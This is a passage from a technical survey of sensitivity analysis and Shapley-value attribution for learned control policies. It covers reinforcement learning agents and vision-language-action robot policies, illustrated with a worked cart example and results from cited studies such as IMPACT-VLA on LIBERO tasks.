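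Weighting by variance suits a question about the whole movement, but on a robot it would let a wide reach outweigh the last few millimetres of a peg insertion, which may decide whether the task succeeds. An analyst who cares about such a phase can report the variance next to each index instead of merging the indices. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues (2025) do this in *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates*, for a policy that picks the ingredients of a chemical reaction one after another. The inputs in their analysis are components of the uncertainty in the reward used to train the policy. The variance of the policy's choices was about 71 for the catalyst and 179 for the additive, so they recommend more caution about the additive, regardless of which component accounts for the largest share of the variance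 at either step.

### A bound from gradients

When pick-and-freeze is too expensive, gradients can at least identify inputs that hardly matter. If an input is uniform between 0 and 1, the variance of a smooth function of it is at most the mean squared slope divided by π². The half-wave cos(πx) reaches this limit, with a variance of 1/2 and a mean squared slope of π²/2. Applying the inequality to one input while holding the others fixed, then averaging over the others and dividing by the variance of the output, gives

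Tᵢ ≤ E[(∂f/∂Xᵢ)²] / (π² Var(Y)).

If an input is uniform over a range of a different width, the right-hand side is multiplied by the width squared. If the input is normal with variance σ², σ² replaces 1/π². *Derivative-based global sensitivity analysis for models with high-dimensional inputs and functional outputs* (Cleaves, Alexanderian and colleagues, 2019) extends the bound to outputs over time by summing the squared gradients and the variances separately, then dividing the first sum by the second.

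This accounts for the range of the inputs, which the cart's gradient of 0.5 did not. If the starting position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one metre, and the goal's standard deviation is one centimetre, the goal's total index is at most 0.0001. If the goal's standard deviation is instead ten metres, the limit is 0.99. For a linear policy with normal inputs, the total index equals the limit.

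The number of backward passes does not grow with d, unlike the number of model evaluations in pick-and-freeze. Cleaves and colleagues also show that a small sample is enough when the squared slopes vary little from point to point. Bounding the effect on a rollout is harder because the analyst has to differentiate through the environment too.

An analyst can dismiss an input whose bound is low, but an input with a high bound may still matter little. Suppose an input adds a slight tremor to an action, with a hundred full waves across the input's range. The slopes are steep although the action barely changes, and the bound is 40,000 times the tremor's actual share of the variance. The bound also fails for outputs that jump. If a gripper command switches from open to closed at a threshold, its derivative is zero on both sides, so the input would appear to have no effect when gradients are averaged.

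### Masks on images

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène et al., 2021) applies Sobol indices to image classifiers. The method divides an image into an 11 × 11 grid and gives each region a random number between 0 and 1, which sets how far the region fades towards a fixed colour. These 121 numbers are the inputs, and the class score is the output. With N = 32, pick-and-freeze needs 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs of the network, about half the 8,000 used by RISE, an earlier random-masking method.

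A region's total index can be much larger than its first-order index. In a picture of a lynx, the tips of the ears affected the classifier's output only when an eye was also visible. Covering one region at a time can miss such effects, because two regions may substitute for each other.

To test the maps, Fel and colleagues greyed out pixels in order of importance and tracked the class score, which should fall quickly if the map is right. On one network the average score was 0.121 for the total indices, 0.123 for integrated gradients, 0.127 for RISE and 0.235 for a random order. Integrated gradients did better than the total indices on three other networks.

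The results for text show how much the stated distribution matters. When the masks removed about half the words of a film review at a time, the total indices scored 0.662 on one network (lower is better), compared with 0.531 for removing one word at a time. When Fel and colleagues removed far fewer words, the indices' score improved to 0.527. An index also has no sign, so they add one by covering each region once and checking whether the network's score rises or falls.

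### A turbulence controller

*Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (Guan, Amoudruz et al., 2026) applies the indices to a learned policy with continuous actions. Climate simulations use grids too coarse for small eddies, so they include a correction for these eddies' effect on the larger flow. The policy sets the strength of this correction in a simplified two-dimensional flow. Its inputs are the amounts of swirling motion at each spatial scale, from eddies as wide as the whole area down to the smallest the grid can represent.

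The largest scales had the highest indices, followed by those near the limit of the grid, while the scales in between had little influence. This fits the physics of the flow because, as Guan and colleagues point out, the large scales hold more than 92% of the kinetic energy and the smallest ones exchange energy directly with the missing eddies. However, an index depends on both how steeply the policy responds to an input and how widely that input varies, so the high indices of the large scales do not mean the policy is most responsive to them. The analysis also covers only the step from input to action and leaves out the closed loop with the flow.

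In another set of policies, Guan and colleagues included five measurements of the local flow. The measurements had first-order indices close to zero, so Guan and colleagues concluded that the policies did not depend on them. But an input can have a first-order index of zero and still affect the output, as the cart's speed setting does. The total indices would have shown whether the policies used the measurements. Policies trained without them reproduced the flow's statistics about as well, so removing them was reasonable even if the first policies had used them.

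### Balancing a pole

The inputs of a sensitivity analysis can also be properties of the machine the agent controls. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Tran, 2025) describes two neural networks trained to balance a pendulum on a motor-driven cart. One learned in a detailed simulation of the laboratory equipment, and the other in a simplified linear simulation without friction. On the real cart, the first kept the pendulum upright even after taps that tilted it by about 14 degrees. The second failed to keep it upright in three of five trials and never held it steady in the other two.

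Xu and Tran then ran both controllers in the detailed simulation and used averaged squared gradients to rank twelve physical parameters by their effect on the motion. Some of the ranks differed considerably.

| Parameter | Controller from the linear simulation | Controller from the detailed simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 1 | 2 |
| Voltage constant of the motor | 2 | 5 |
| Damping of the cart | 5 | 9 |
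| Length of the pendulum | 6 | 1 |

The equations of the cart and pendulum were the same in both cases, so the differences come from the controllers. A parameter's influence on a rollout therefore depends on both the policy and the machine. Xu and Tran suggest that the cart's damping, which the linear simulation left out, may be one of the main reasons the second controller failed. The ranking is consistent with this but is weak evidence, because it orders upper limits on the total indices, and the indices themselves may be in a different order. Training a controller in the linear simulation with only the damping restored would test this more directly.

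A follow-up, *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (Xu and Tran, 2026), used a similar analysis to decide which parameters to vary at random while training a controller to swing the pendulum up. Xu and Tran chose three motor constants with low to moderate effects and varied them by up to 5%. Only the controller trained this way worked on the real equipment. Those trained with four or with all parameters varying by up to 10% failed, as did those trained with no variation. The number of parameters and the size of the variation changed together, so the trials cannot show which made the difference. The analysis was of a pendulum falling without a controller, although the earlier study had found that a controller changes which parameters matter.

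### Explaining a single run

A share of the variance over many runs does not explain why a robot dropped a particular cup. For the cart, the goal accounts for 98% of the variance in the final position, but if the goal is at 0 and the cart starts at 2, the cart ends at 0.25 entirely because of where it started.

Rare events make the gap wider. Suppose the cart has an obstacle sensor that triggers in 1% of runs and then sets the action to zero. Its first-order index is zero and its total index is 0.01, so an analyst might well discard it. But the sensor completely determines the action in the runs where it triggers, and those may be the runs an accident investigator cares about.

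One response is to specify a narrower distribution of inputs. Fel and colleagues vary masks over a single picture, so their indices describe the network's behaviour only around that picture. An analyst could likewise vary a robot's inputs around their values just before it dropped the cup. The chosen range is then part of the explanation. If it is very narrow, each input's share of the variance in a smooth policy's output depends only on the policy's gradients at that point and the input variances the analyst has chosen, so the method adds little to a saliency map.

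Another response is to use the terms of the Hoeffding decomposition directly, without squaring and averaging them. For the cart's final position, the goal's term is 7g/8 and the start's term is x₀/8. In the run above they equal 0 and 0.25, which correctly assigns the whole displacement to the start. The terms are signed, and adding them to the mean gives the run's output. They still depend on the stated distribution, because each term measures a departure from an average over that distribution.

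Joint terms are harder to assign to individual inputs. With the speed setting at 1.5, the goal at 1 and the cart at 0, the first action is 0.75. The goal's own term contributes 0.5 and the speed setting's contributes nothing. The remaining 0.25 arises because a distant goal and a fast setting occur together, and the decomposition has no rule for dividing it between them.

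## Dividing credit among features with Shapley values

The Shapley formula provides such a rule by splitting each joint term equally among the inputs involved. At the fast speed setting, the goal receives its own 0.5 plus half of the joint 0.25, for a total of 0.625, and the speed setting receives the other 0.125. The two shares add up to the whole action of 0.75. The formula can divide any quantity this way, including one that nobody meant to explain. Beechey and colleagues therefore recommend first deciding what about the agent needs explaining, and only then deriving the attribution from axioms, which are conditions that any fair division should satisfy.

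### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Several researchers had already applied SHAP, a software package that computes Shapley values, to agents that learn from numerical rewards. Some applied it to the policy, and others to the value function, which estimates the total reward the agent will collect from a given state onwards (its return). The researchers often left it unclear what the resulting credits explained.

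Beechey and colleagues distinguish three targets. Behaviour is the agent's choice of action in a given state. Outcomes are the consequences of that behaviour, and Beechey and colleagues focus on the expected return. Predictions are estimates of those outcomes by the agent or an observer.

A game of tic-tac-toe shows the difference between outcomes and predictions. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the value function is zero for every position. As a result, no square gets credit for the prediction. But in one position, the agent will lose unless it blocks a line. The opponent's two marks on that line get the most credit for the outcome, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block it.

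Conversely, a feature can get credit for a prediction when it deserves none for the outcome. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes a grid in which the best move from every square is north. The agent would do equally well without observing anything, so neither coordinate deserves credit for the outcome. But in one starting square, the north–south coordinate gets a credit of −0.5 for the prediction because it shows that the agent has further to go than average.

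### The axioms

In each game, the players are the features of one state, which are the separate numbers the agent observes. A coalition is a group of features whose values the agent knows. The Shapley value is the only division of credit that satisfies four axioms: efficiency (the credits add up to the whole), linearity (the credits for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of each game's credits), symmetry (features that contribute equally get equal credit) and nullity (a feature that never makes a difference gets zero). For behaviour, the whole is the difference between the agent's action when it knows all the features and its action when it knows none, and linearity applies to a policy that takes a weighted average of two others.

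Beechey and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that nullity follows from the other three axioms. Splitting the total equally among all features satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it violates nullity by giving credit to features the policy ignores. The error does not affect their main result, that only the Shapley value satisfies these axioms, because that result assumes all four.

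### Dividing the mean action

When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, Shapley values can divide the probability of the chosen action among the features. This does not work for a motor command, which can take any value in a range, because the probability that a policy outputs any exact value, such as 0.5, is zero.

Beechey and colleagues consider a common type of continuous policy, which computes a mean action μ(s) from the state s and then draws the actual action from a normal distribution around it with a fixed variance σ². The features share credit for the mean. The value of a coalition C is

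v(C) = E[μ(S) | S_C = s_C],

where S is a state drawn at random from those the policy visits, in proportion to how often it visits them, and S_C = s_C means that S matches the current state on every feature in C. In other words, the analyst collects the visited states that agree with what the agent knows, and averages the mean action over them. Putting these values into the Shapley formula gives credits that sum to μ(s) − E[μ(S)], the amount by which the current mean action differs from the policy's average.

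Their justification is that v(C) is the best approximation to the full policy that uses only the features in C. Write ω for the average above and h for any other function of the same features. The expected squared error of h then splits into two parts:

E[(μ − h)²] = E[(μ − ω)²] + E[(ω − h)²].

The cross term vanishes because, among states that share the known features, ω − h is constant and μ − ω averages to zero. The first part does not depend on h, and the second is zero only when h equals ω (except perhaps in states the policy never visits). If even ω, the best approximation, differs greatly from μ, the policy's actions depend on the missing features.

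Beechey and colleagues give no continuous example, but the cart can serve as one. Suppose the cart is at 0 on the first step and its goal is at 1, so its action is 1/2. Suppose also that starting positions and goals are independent and normally distributed around zero. The states the policy visits come equally from all three steps of its runs, so in some of them the cart has already covered part of the distance to its goal.

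| Known features | Expected action |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Position only | 0 |
| Goal only | 7/24 |
| Both | 1/2 |

If we know only the position, goals to the left and right are equally likely, so the expected action is zero. If we know only the goal, the expected action is the average of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which is 7/24. The goal therefore adds 7/24 if we learn it first and 1/2 if we learn it second, and its credit is the average of the two, 19/48 or about 0.40. The position adds nothing if we learn it first and 5/24 if we learn it second, so its credit is 5/48, or about 0.10.

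Multiplying the gradient by the input gave the position no credit at this step. Its Shapley value is a fifth of the total because, if we know the cart is still at 0, we can infer that it has not yet moved towards its goal and will make a larger move than average. This credit reflects the cart's progress through the run, although the game is defined for a single action.

### Two road signs

The main example in the 2025 paper is a car that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. The sign at the first junction points right and reads 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and reads 2 miles. The car gets −1 for each move and an extra 10 for reaching its destination, so its return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to an equally long route. Turning right at the second would take the car off the map and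 end the run with a return of −1.

To compute Shapley values, the analyst must say what the car would do if it could see only part of a sign. Beechey and colleagues compare two agents that drive identically when they can see the whole sign. Agent A uses only the direction and turns at random if the direction is hidden. Agent B can use either the direction or the distance, because the distance also identifies the junction, and turns at random only if both are hidden.

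| Junction | Credit for | Agent A: direction | Agent A: distance | Agent B: direction | Agent B: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Return | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Return | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At the first junction, the direction gets credit for the turn, since the car would otherwise have turned right only half the time. It gets none for the return, which is 8 either way. An engineer who looked only at behaviour might spend money making this sign easier to read without improving the journey.

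At the second junction, a random turn has an expected return of (9 − 1)/2 = 4, so the sign as a whole adds 5. For Agent A, the direction gets all of this credit. For Agent B, whichever feature becomes known first adds 5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 2.5.

On this route the distance always predicts which way the car will turn, so averaging over visited states gives the same credits as assuming Agent B. The distance would get half the credit even if the car's software read only the arrow. Credit computed this way measures how well a feature predicts the action, which may differ from how much the policy uses that feature.

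### Withholding information at one state

In the outcome game, a coalition's value is the expected return if the agent observes only the coalition's features each time it visits the explained state, and all features in every other state. Any change in the expected return therefore comes from the information missing at that state.

As a small example, consider an agent that starts in one of two squares on a grid. The best move is east from the first square and north from all the others. If the agent moves into a wall, it loses one point and stays where it was. Starting from the first square, its return is 6 when it receives both coordinates, x and y. When it receives neither, it moves east with a probability of only 1/7, because the first square makes up a seventh of the states it visits. It then needs seven attempts on average to move east, and the expected return falls to 0. The expected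 return is 6 with x alone and 4 with y alone, so x gets a credit of 4 and y gets 2.

In the second square, y gets negative credit. Without either coordinate, the agent moves north, the correct action there, with probability 6/7. If it learns only y, it knows that it is in one of the two starting squares, and its probability of moving north drops to 2/3. The expected return falls from 6.83 to 6.5, so accurate but incomplete information can reduce an agent's return. Averaged over both orders of revealing the coordinates, y gets about −0.17 and x about 0.33.

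A robot with continuous sensor readings will almost never be in exactly the same state twice, so the outcome game would withhold information for a single decision. If the cart has no information at its first step, its expected action is zero and it stays at 0. It then makes two normal moves and ends 1/4 from the goal, compared with 1/8 with full information. All the information at the first step therefore reduces the final distance by only 1/8.

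The 2023 paper also has a version that removes features in every state. With no information at any step, the cart would never move and would end at a distance of 1, so the features would share a credit of 7/8. Beechey and colleagues suggest this version for questions such as which parts of a road system matter most to a self-driving car. In the grid, this version gives x an average credit of 1.43 and y 0.64. The one-state version is better for finding what a reading contributed at a particular moment, but most of those contributions will be tiny for a policy that corrects itself many times a second.

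### From one number to a sequence

The continuous game divides a single number among the features, so a robot arm with seven action values needs seven separate games, and a chunk of eight such actions needs 56. Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's credit for any weighted sum of action values is the same weighted sum of its credits for the individual values. For example, its credit for the total forward displacement over a chunk is the sum of its credits for the eight forward displacements. This does not extend to the length of the path or the success of a grasp, which are not weighted sums of the actions.

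Beechey and colleagues do not define a game for a whole sequence of actions. The outcome game comes closest because the return covers the rest of the run, but it credits only the features observed at one state. They leave extending it to continuous actions for later work.

Averaging the credits over a run does not solve the problem either. Beechey and colleagues prove that every feature's average credit for an action probability is zero over all the states a policy visits. The same is true for mean actions, because each coalition's value averages to the policy's overall mean, so the differences between coalitions cancel. An analyst can average the absolute values of the credits instead, but those averages no longer add up to anything the agent did.

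The mean can also be misleading. If a robot's hand passes an obstacle on the left in half of the matching states and on the right in the others, the average action moves the hand straight into the obstacle. That average minimizes squared error, but the policy would never take that action. Flow-matching policies, which can produce very different actions from the same image, may have this problem even when every feature is known.

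Images raise a further difficulty because a single pixel is seldom a meaningful feature. The 2023 paper suggests giving credit to groups of features. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) instead uses a network to compress frames from Atari games into 16 numbers, and computes Shapley values for those. An analyst then has to work out what each number represents.

### Learning to estimate the credits

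With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, and each coalition's value is an average over the visited states. Minesweeper on a board of 16 squares, with about 175,000 states, was close to the limit of what Beechey and colleagues could compute exactly. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the credits instead.

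One network learns the coalition values. In training, it receives a visited state in which a random set of features has been replaced by a value those features never take, and it predicts the action probability that the policy computes from the complete state. Several states may look the same once some of their features are missing, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the policy's probabilities over those states, which is the coalition's value.

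A second network takes a complete state and outputs an estimated credit φ̂ᵢ for every feature. Its training minimises the average of

[v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ]²

over visited states and random coalitions, where the sum runs over the features in C. The probability of choosing a coalition of size k is proportional to 1/[B(n, k) · k · (n − k)], where B(n, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. With these weights, and with the credits constrained to add up to the right total, the exact solution is the Shapley value. The network does not obey the constraint by itself, so Beechey and Şimşek divide any remaining difference equally among the features. Outcomes require a third network, which estimates the return when the agent has only partial information at the explained state.

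They tested the method on versions of Mastermind, a game in which the agent guesses a hidden code and receives clues. In the smallest version, with 8 features and 53 states, each network's mean squared error fell below 0.01. At 0.01, estimates would typically be off by about 0.1, which is large compared with a credit of 0.25, as in the road sign example. They could check behaviour and predictions against exact values for up to 15 features and just over 100,000 states.

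The largest version had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. The first network needed about 1.2 million training updates and the second about 0.7 million, about as many as for a version with 24 features and 43 million states. But nobody could compute the correct credits for comparison. As Beechey and Şimşek point out, a low training error for the second network shows only that its outputs match the first network's values, which may be wrong.

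They also tried removing the first network. Whenever training the second network requires a coalition's value, the program randomly picks one visited state that matches the known features and uses the policy's action probability in that state as the value. The individual values are noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the smallest game, this halved the total training time and gave credits as accurate as those from exact coalition values.

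All of these experiments used discrete actions. Beechey and Şimşek expect the method to adapt easily to continuous actions but consider continuous states a harder problem. Two recorded joint angles are almost never identical, so a search for visited states that match the known features would usually find only the current state. The analyst would need a model of which readings tend to occur together, and errors in that model would affect every feature's credit.

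### What the axioms leave open

Shapley's theorem, as stated in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), applies to any function v that assigns values to coalitions, however the analyst obtains v. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) calls the choice of v the most significant decision in feature attribution and notes that no way of dividing the credit can correct a poor choice. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists methods that apply the same formula to different choices of v. For example, some retrain the model on every subset of features, while others average the outputs of one trained model.

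The examples above support this criticism. Agents A and B behave identically with full information, and both sets of credits satisfy the axioms, yet the distance gets no credit in one set and half the credit in the other. The cart's position gets about 0.10 when the analyst averages over matching states, but zero when the analyst fills in each missing feature independently of the known one.

The choice of output matters just as much. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, computed credits for the same model's probability, log-odds, and yes-or-no decision. The signs of the credits and the most important feature could differ among the three.

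The same thing happens with the cart if the analyst explains the effort of its first move, a², instead of the move itself. This example uses only first steps, where the position and goal are independent with variance 1. With the cart at 0 and the goal at 1, the goal gets all the credit for the action, 0.5, and the position gets none. The effort is 0.25, which is 0.25 below the average of 0.5. Knowing that the goal is at 1 leaves the expected effort at 0.5, because 1 is a typical distance from the centre. Knowing that the cart is at 0 lowers it to 0.25. The position therefore gets all the credit for the effort, −0.25, and the goal gets none.

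Critics also question the axioms themselves. *Feature Importance* (2023) challenges the requirements that the importance of features should add up and that it should depend on every possible subset. An engineer deciding whether to remove a camera needs to compare the robot with and without it, with all the other sensors in place. The Shapley value averages this comparison with many others, including some in which the robot has almost no sensors. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), the value matches intuition best when a model simply adds up the effects of its inputs. When inputs have a joint effect, dividing it equally among them is harder to justify.

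Beechey and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say that the explanation depends critically on how the agent would act with partial information, that other definitions of a coalition's value are possible, and that the credits do not reveal causal mechanisms. Their least-squares result gives a reason for choosing one definition, but it relies on measuring closeness by the squared error in the action, an assumption that does not follow from the axioms. Under this measure, a one-centimetre error counts the same in open space as at the edge of a table.

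## Explaining the outcome by re-running the task

A fourth approach is to judge an input by whether the task ends differently without it, because whether a one-centimetre error matters depends on what happens next. The analyst replaces the input for part of a run, lets the policy react to what follows, and compares the outcome with that of an undisturbed run.

If the analyst replaces the cart's goal reading with its mean, zero, at only one step, the action at that step becomes −x/2 instead of (g − x)/2. The action changes by g/2 at any step, but the final position changes less when the replacement comes earlier, because every later step halves the error. The last column is for a cart that starts at 0 with its goal at 1.

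| Step without the goal reading | Change in that action | Change in final position | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 7/8 |
| 1 | g/2 | g/8 | 3/4 |
| 2 | g/2 | g/4 | 5/8 |
| 3 | g/2 | g/2 | 3/8 |

The goal reading is equally important at all three steps when judged by its effect on the immediate action, but the last reading matters four times as much as the first when judged by where the cart ends up. In other tasks, the first reading can matter more than the last. For example, if a bad first movement knocks the cup over, no later action will make up for it.

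Some early work replaced the policy's decisions instead of its inputs. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) ranks the states an agent visits in a game, then lets the policy act only in the top-ranked states and substitutes a default action everywhere else. The fewer states the policy needs to recover most of its original score, the better the ranking. Repeating the previous action was usually a better default than acting at random. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023) uses the same substitution. Both methods identify which decisions matter, but not which inputs led to them.

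Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* that the effect of a change can depend heavily on when it is made. In a simulated assembly task, a policy that used only camera images controlled the robot, except during one ten-step period when a second policy, which also used readings of the gripper's position, chose the actions. The swap had little effect while the arm was moving steadily forward, but it clearly hurt performance while the arm was locating the base or fitting the parts together.

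### Dividing a run into phases

Kim and Park developed IMPACT-VLA, a method that estimates which inputs a policy needs in each part of a task. They applied it to OpenVLA-OFT, the VLA that Kim, Finn and Liang trained to output eight actions per call. The policy has four kinds of input, or modalities: an image from a camera viewing the whole scene, an image from a camera on the robot's wrist, the written instruction, and proprioception, which here means eight numbers describing the state of the arm and gripper.

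The method starts from one successful run, called the reference run, and looks for moments at which the motion changes. For a possible change at a given step, it compares the average action before and after, separately for each action channel:

C = √[n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] · |mean before − mean after|.

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of steps before and after the change, and the actions are in units of the channel's standard deviation. The square root gives more weight to changes with many steps on both sides. A change counts if C is above 5 and there are at least eight steps on each side.

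Suppose a run lasts 80 steps, and the gripper command is −1 (open) for the first 43 and 1 (closed) for the other 37. The standard deviation is close to 1, so the means differ by about 2 standard deviations and C is about 8.9, well above the threshold. But step 43 falls in the middle of an action chunk, when the policy receives no new input that the analyst could replace, so the method moves the boundary to the nearest policy call, at step 40. It also merges changes in different channels within eight steps of each other, and joins any phase shorter than one chunk to its neighbour.

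The 30 tasks that Kim and Park studied had between three and six phases, and half had five. Each pairing of a phase with a modality, such as the wrist camera in the second phase, forms a block, so a task with five phases has 20 blocks. These blocks are the players in the Shapley formula.

### Repeating the task with some inputs replaced

To measure the value of a group of blocks, Kim and Park reset the simulator to the start of the reference run and let the policy attempt the task again. During each phase, they replace the input from any modality whose block for that phase is outside the group. In the main experiments, they replace a camera's image with an average image, proprioception with an average state, and the instruction with an empty string. The value of the group is the probability that the attempt succeeds.

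The policy receives new observations of the current scene at every call. If the hand has missed the cup, replaying images from the reference run would wrongly show the policy that the robot is holding it. Beechey and colleagues' outcome game also counts later consequences, but it withholds information at a single state, whereas a block covers a whole phase.

With 20 blocks, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible groups. Instead of testing every group, Kim and Park sample 128 random orders of the blocks. For each order, they run the task with all 20 blocks replaced, then restore the blocks one at a time and rerun the task after each restoration, for a total of 21 runs. A block gets a credit of 1 if restoring it turns failure into success, −1 if it turns success into failure, and 0 otherwise. Its estimated Shapley value is its average credit over the 128 orders.

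This takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 rollouts per task. Kim and colleagues measured 0.112 seconds per call for the version of the policy with all four inputs, and the shortest tasks allow at most 28 calls, so running the network for all the rollouts would take about two and a half hours. Trying every group once would take 38 days. On a real robot, 2,688 rollouts of 20 seconds each would take 15 hours, and someone would have to put the objects back after each one.

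Kim and Park checked the sampling on small artificial games for which they could compute exact Shapley values. With 128 orders, the average error stayed below 0.03, and the correlation between the estimated and true rankings stayed above 0.89. An error of that size would be large on a robot task, because the credits add up to at most 1, so 20 blocks get at most 0.05 each on average. The estimates should identify the few blocks that matter most, but the order of the rest is less certain.

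The fixed phase boundaries also cause difficulty because they stay at the same time steps in every run, even if a missing input delays the robot. The third phase might cover lifting the cup in the reference run but reaching for it in a slower one, so the same block can represent the wrist image during different movements.

### Which inputs mattered when

The tasks came from three suites of the LIBERO benchmark, ten from each. The most important inputs differed between suites and changed during a run.

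| Suite | What differs between its tasks | Important early | Important later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Layout of the objects | Wrist camera | Proprioception |
| Object | Object to handle | Wrist camera | Scene camera |
| Goal | What to do | Instruction | Wrist camera, proprioception |

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the modality with the highest credit changed at least once from one phase to the next. This count includes some partial changes, because Kim and Park treat modalities with equal credit as jointly dominant. If no input mattered in a phase, for example, all four modalities would be dominant. Of the 92 changes they found, 37 were complete, meaning that no modality was dominant both before and after.

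Experiments that removed one input support parts of this account. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction for the whole run. It still succeeded in 96% of trials on the Object suite, but in only 12% on the Goal suite. They explain that the policy can often infer the task from the scene in the Object suite, but that scenes in the Goal suite leave the task ambiguous. This fits the high early credit for the instruction in the Goal suite. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, also found that success on the Object suite hardly fell, but they saw a significant drop only in a fourth suite of longer tasks, so the two studies disagree about the Goal suite.

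The wrist camera's importance early in the task fits an experiment on another VLA, π0.5. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced its wrist image with a black frame. The policy succeeded in 21.3% of simulated trials when the image was black from the start, and in 77.3% when it went black only after the gripper had closed. Much of the image's value therefore came before or during the grasp. But some of the difference arises because the later blackout covers less of the run, and a comparison of phases of unequal length has the same problem.

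Kim and Park repeated their analysis with three other replacements for the camera images: plain grey, a heavy blur and random noise. The rank correlations between the resulting credits ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, and the top three blocks overlapped by 86% to 93%. Kim and Park recommend relying on the rankings more than on the sizes of the credits. They appear to have kept the same replacements for proprioception and the instruction throughout, which may have made the agreement higher.

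### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion test whether a ranking has picked out the inputs that matter. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced them under these names for image classifiers. Fel and colleagues tested their maps by deletion, removing pixels in order of importance to see how fast the class score fell. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds the pixels in the same order to see how fast the class probability rises.

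For the robot's deletion test, Kim and Park replaced the top one to five blocks, re-ran the task, and measured how much success was lost. For the insertion test, they kept only those blocks and measured how much success returned. The scores below are partial areas under the resulting curves, roughly an average over the five block counts. Higher is better on both tests. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a low deletion score because they measured the remaining probability, whereas the deletion score here measures lost success.

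| Method of ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within one phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Replacing one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

IMPACT-VLA clearly did better on both tests than a ranking by the immediate change in the action, which Kim and Park call static action perturbation. Some advantage was to be expected, since IMPACT-VLA ranks blocks by their effect on success and the tests measure success with the same replacements. The result still shows that the immediate change in an action is an imperfect guide to which inputs a task depends on. But static action perturbation takes less computation and has some value, since its score of 0.670 is far above the score for a random order.

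IMPACT-VLA's gains over simpler methods of re-running the task are less clear. One such method computes Shapley values for the four modalities in one phase while keeping all other phases intact, so it considers only 16 combinations per phase. Its scores were not clearly different from IMPACT-VLA's on either deletion or insertion. Another method replaces one block at a time, which requires only 21 conditions for a task with 20 blocks, though each needs repeated runs. It did about as well as IMPACT-VLA on deletion but scored clearly lower on insertion.

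The cart shows why replacing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter. With the start at 0 and the goal at 1, the goal readings at the three steps contribute 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 to the final position. Suppose the cart succeeds if it stops within 0.4 of the goal, so it must reach at least 0.6. It then needs the third reading and either of the other two. Replacing only the first or only the second doesn't change whether the cart succeeds, so both get the same score as an input the cart never uses. The Shapley formula gives them 1/6 each and the third reading 2/3.

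All the insertion scores were low. With 20 blocks, keeping the top five leaves the policy an average of one input per phase, which is seldom enough to complete a task. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) raises a similar objection to insertion for images, because insertion starts from something unlike any real picture, whereas deletion starts from the original and at first stays close to it. Kim and Park therefore use their insertion scores only to compare rankings.

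They also tested whether dividing the run into phases helps. They added up each modality's credits over all phases, replaced the modality with the highest total, and measured the loss of success. The loss was 0.915 without phases, 0.931 with phases of equal length, and 0.948 with phases that followed changes in the motion. These differences are small but statistically clear. However, the test checks only whether the method picked the right modality, not whether it found the right moment.

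### Effects that depend on other phases

An input's effect on success can depend on which inputs the policy receives in other phases. For an earlier block i and a later block j, Kim and Park measure this as the average of

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

over different groups S of the remaining blocks, where v is the probability of success. A positive result means the two blocks add more together than their separate effects would suggest. A negative one means that each can partly stand in for the other, or that one weakens the other's effect.

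For the cart's first two readings, the expression is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when the third reading is intact and 0 when it is missing, so its average is −1/2. For the first and third readings, the average is +1/2. These interactions come entirely from the definition of success, because the readings' effects on the final position add up. Some of the interactions in the robot tasks could also come from how success is defined.

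The strongest positive interaction was between the wrist image early in a run and proprioception later. One plausible reason is that knowing where the arm is helps the robot place an object only if it has picked the object up. To check that such patterns were not due to chance, Kim and Park remeasured the strongest interactions with new groups S. The 52 positive pairs averaged +0.182 and the 38 negative pairs −0.066, compared with +0.006 for 60 pairs that had shown almost no interaction the first time. The negative interactions were less consistent from pair to pair.

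About 31% of the pairs had a negative interaction. In these pairs, the later block added 0.025 to the success rate when the earlier one was intact and 0.082, about 3.3 times as much, when it was missing. The direction of this change largely follows from how Kim and Park chose the pairs, because a negative interaction means that the later block adds more when the earlier one is missing. The repeated measurement is better evidence that some inputs compensate for others.

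### Reaching the goal by a different path

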